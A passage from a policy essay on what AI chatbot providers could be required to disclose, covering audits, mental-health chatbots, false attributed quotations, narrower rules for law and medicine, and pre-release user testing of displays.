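| Enforcing copyright | Shows which collections and sites to investigate | Little use | Links identify some of the pages a system retrieved |
| Outside audit | Reveals gaps to test, and test questions the model may have seen in training | Show how consistent a model is | Shows whether citations support claims and which outlets a system favours |
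| Research | Lets scientists connect a model's behaviour with its data, if the corpus is open | Help measure guessing and shared errors | Tracks the quality of citations over time |
| Journalism | Shows whose work or personal data a company used | Help reporters avoid presenting a rare answer as typical | Lets reporters find misquotations and fake links |

These purposes require more detail than a user could absorb, but that detail does not always have to be displayed publicly. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question 50 times without every user seeing 50 answers. To interpret the results, the auditor would need to know the model's version and temperature setting, so requiring companies to disclose those would be more useful than requiring them to show drafts. A company could also give an auditor details of its training data that it would not publish.

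*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which discusses people who use chatbots for advice and emotional support, notes that EU law mainly requires a general chatbot to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Few rules make companies report how well these chatbots work for particular groups, such as adolescents or people with severe mental illness. A clinic choosing a chatbot would learn more from performance figures for these groups than from a list of crawled websites.

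Some people also need disclosures to correct false statements about themselves. A website attributed a quotation about robot actors to Reuben Binns and placed him at Cambridge. Binns works at Oxford and did not recall speaking to the site. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model invented the quotation. Data protection law gives people a right to have false personal data corrected, but researchers are still studying whether a provider can remove a false statement from a model. Binns and Edwards conclude that remedies for one person at a time are too limited.

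### Narrower rules

A disclosure rule could apply only where errors are most dangerous, such as in law and medicine. Professionals in these fields are already obliged to check their work and trained to use sources. A clinician who can see the literature behind a suggested diagnosis can compare it with the patient's condition. But even there, a source label has to show more than that the source exists. In American federal courts, a party to a civil case usually has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the federal government is involved. A chatbot could cite the 30-day rule accurately in a case against the government and still give dangerous advice. For this reason, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable.

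Deciding which products such a rule should cover would be hard. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes mental health products whose makers call them "wellness" tools to avoid medical regulation while advertising "clinical-grade AI". People also ask general chatbots about both drug doses and recipes. A rule that covered only medical products would miss both kinds of product, while one that covered medical questions would depend on software to recognize them.

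Disclosure on request would cost less. It suits rightsholders, who know which site they want to ask about, and users who only occasionally want a second answer. In the film-review experiment, people who asked for second opinions accepted fewer of the AI's errors, at least when those opinions usually agreed with the AI. But the people who most need a warning may never ask for one. In the medical experiment, participants who saw the AI's answers opened its links on only about a third of the questions.

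A third rule would require providers to test a display on users before releasing it. The company would have to show that the display improves decisions, which is the weakest premise of the argument for a duty. The test should include right and wrong answers and report how often people accept each. A company would need roughly 300 judgements in each group to detect a fall from 78% to 68% in agreement with wrong answers, and somewhat more if each person gave several. This is cheap by industry standards. Kim and colleagues paid $5 to each of the 656 people who completed their medical experiment, or $3,280 in all.

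A company that ran its own test could choose easy questions or unusually good sources, so an outside body should select both. Companies would also need to repeat the test when a model changed. By the same calculation as in the table above, first-person doubt on every answer would help users of a chatbot that is right half the time, but slightly harm users of one that is right 80% of the time.
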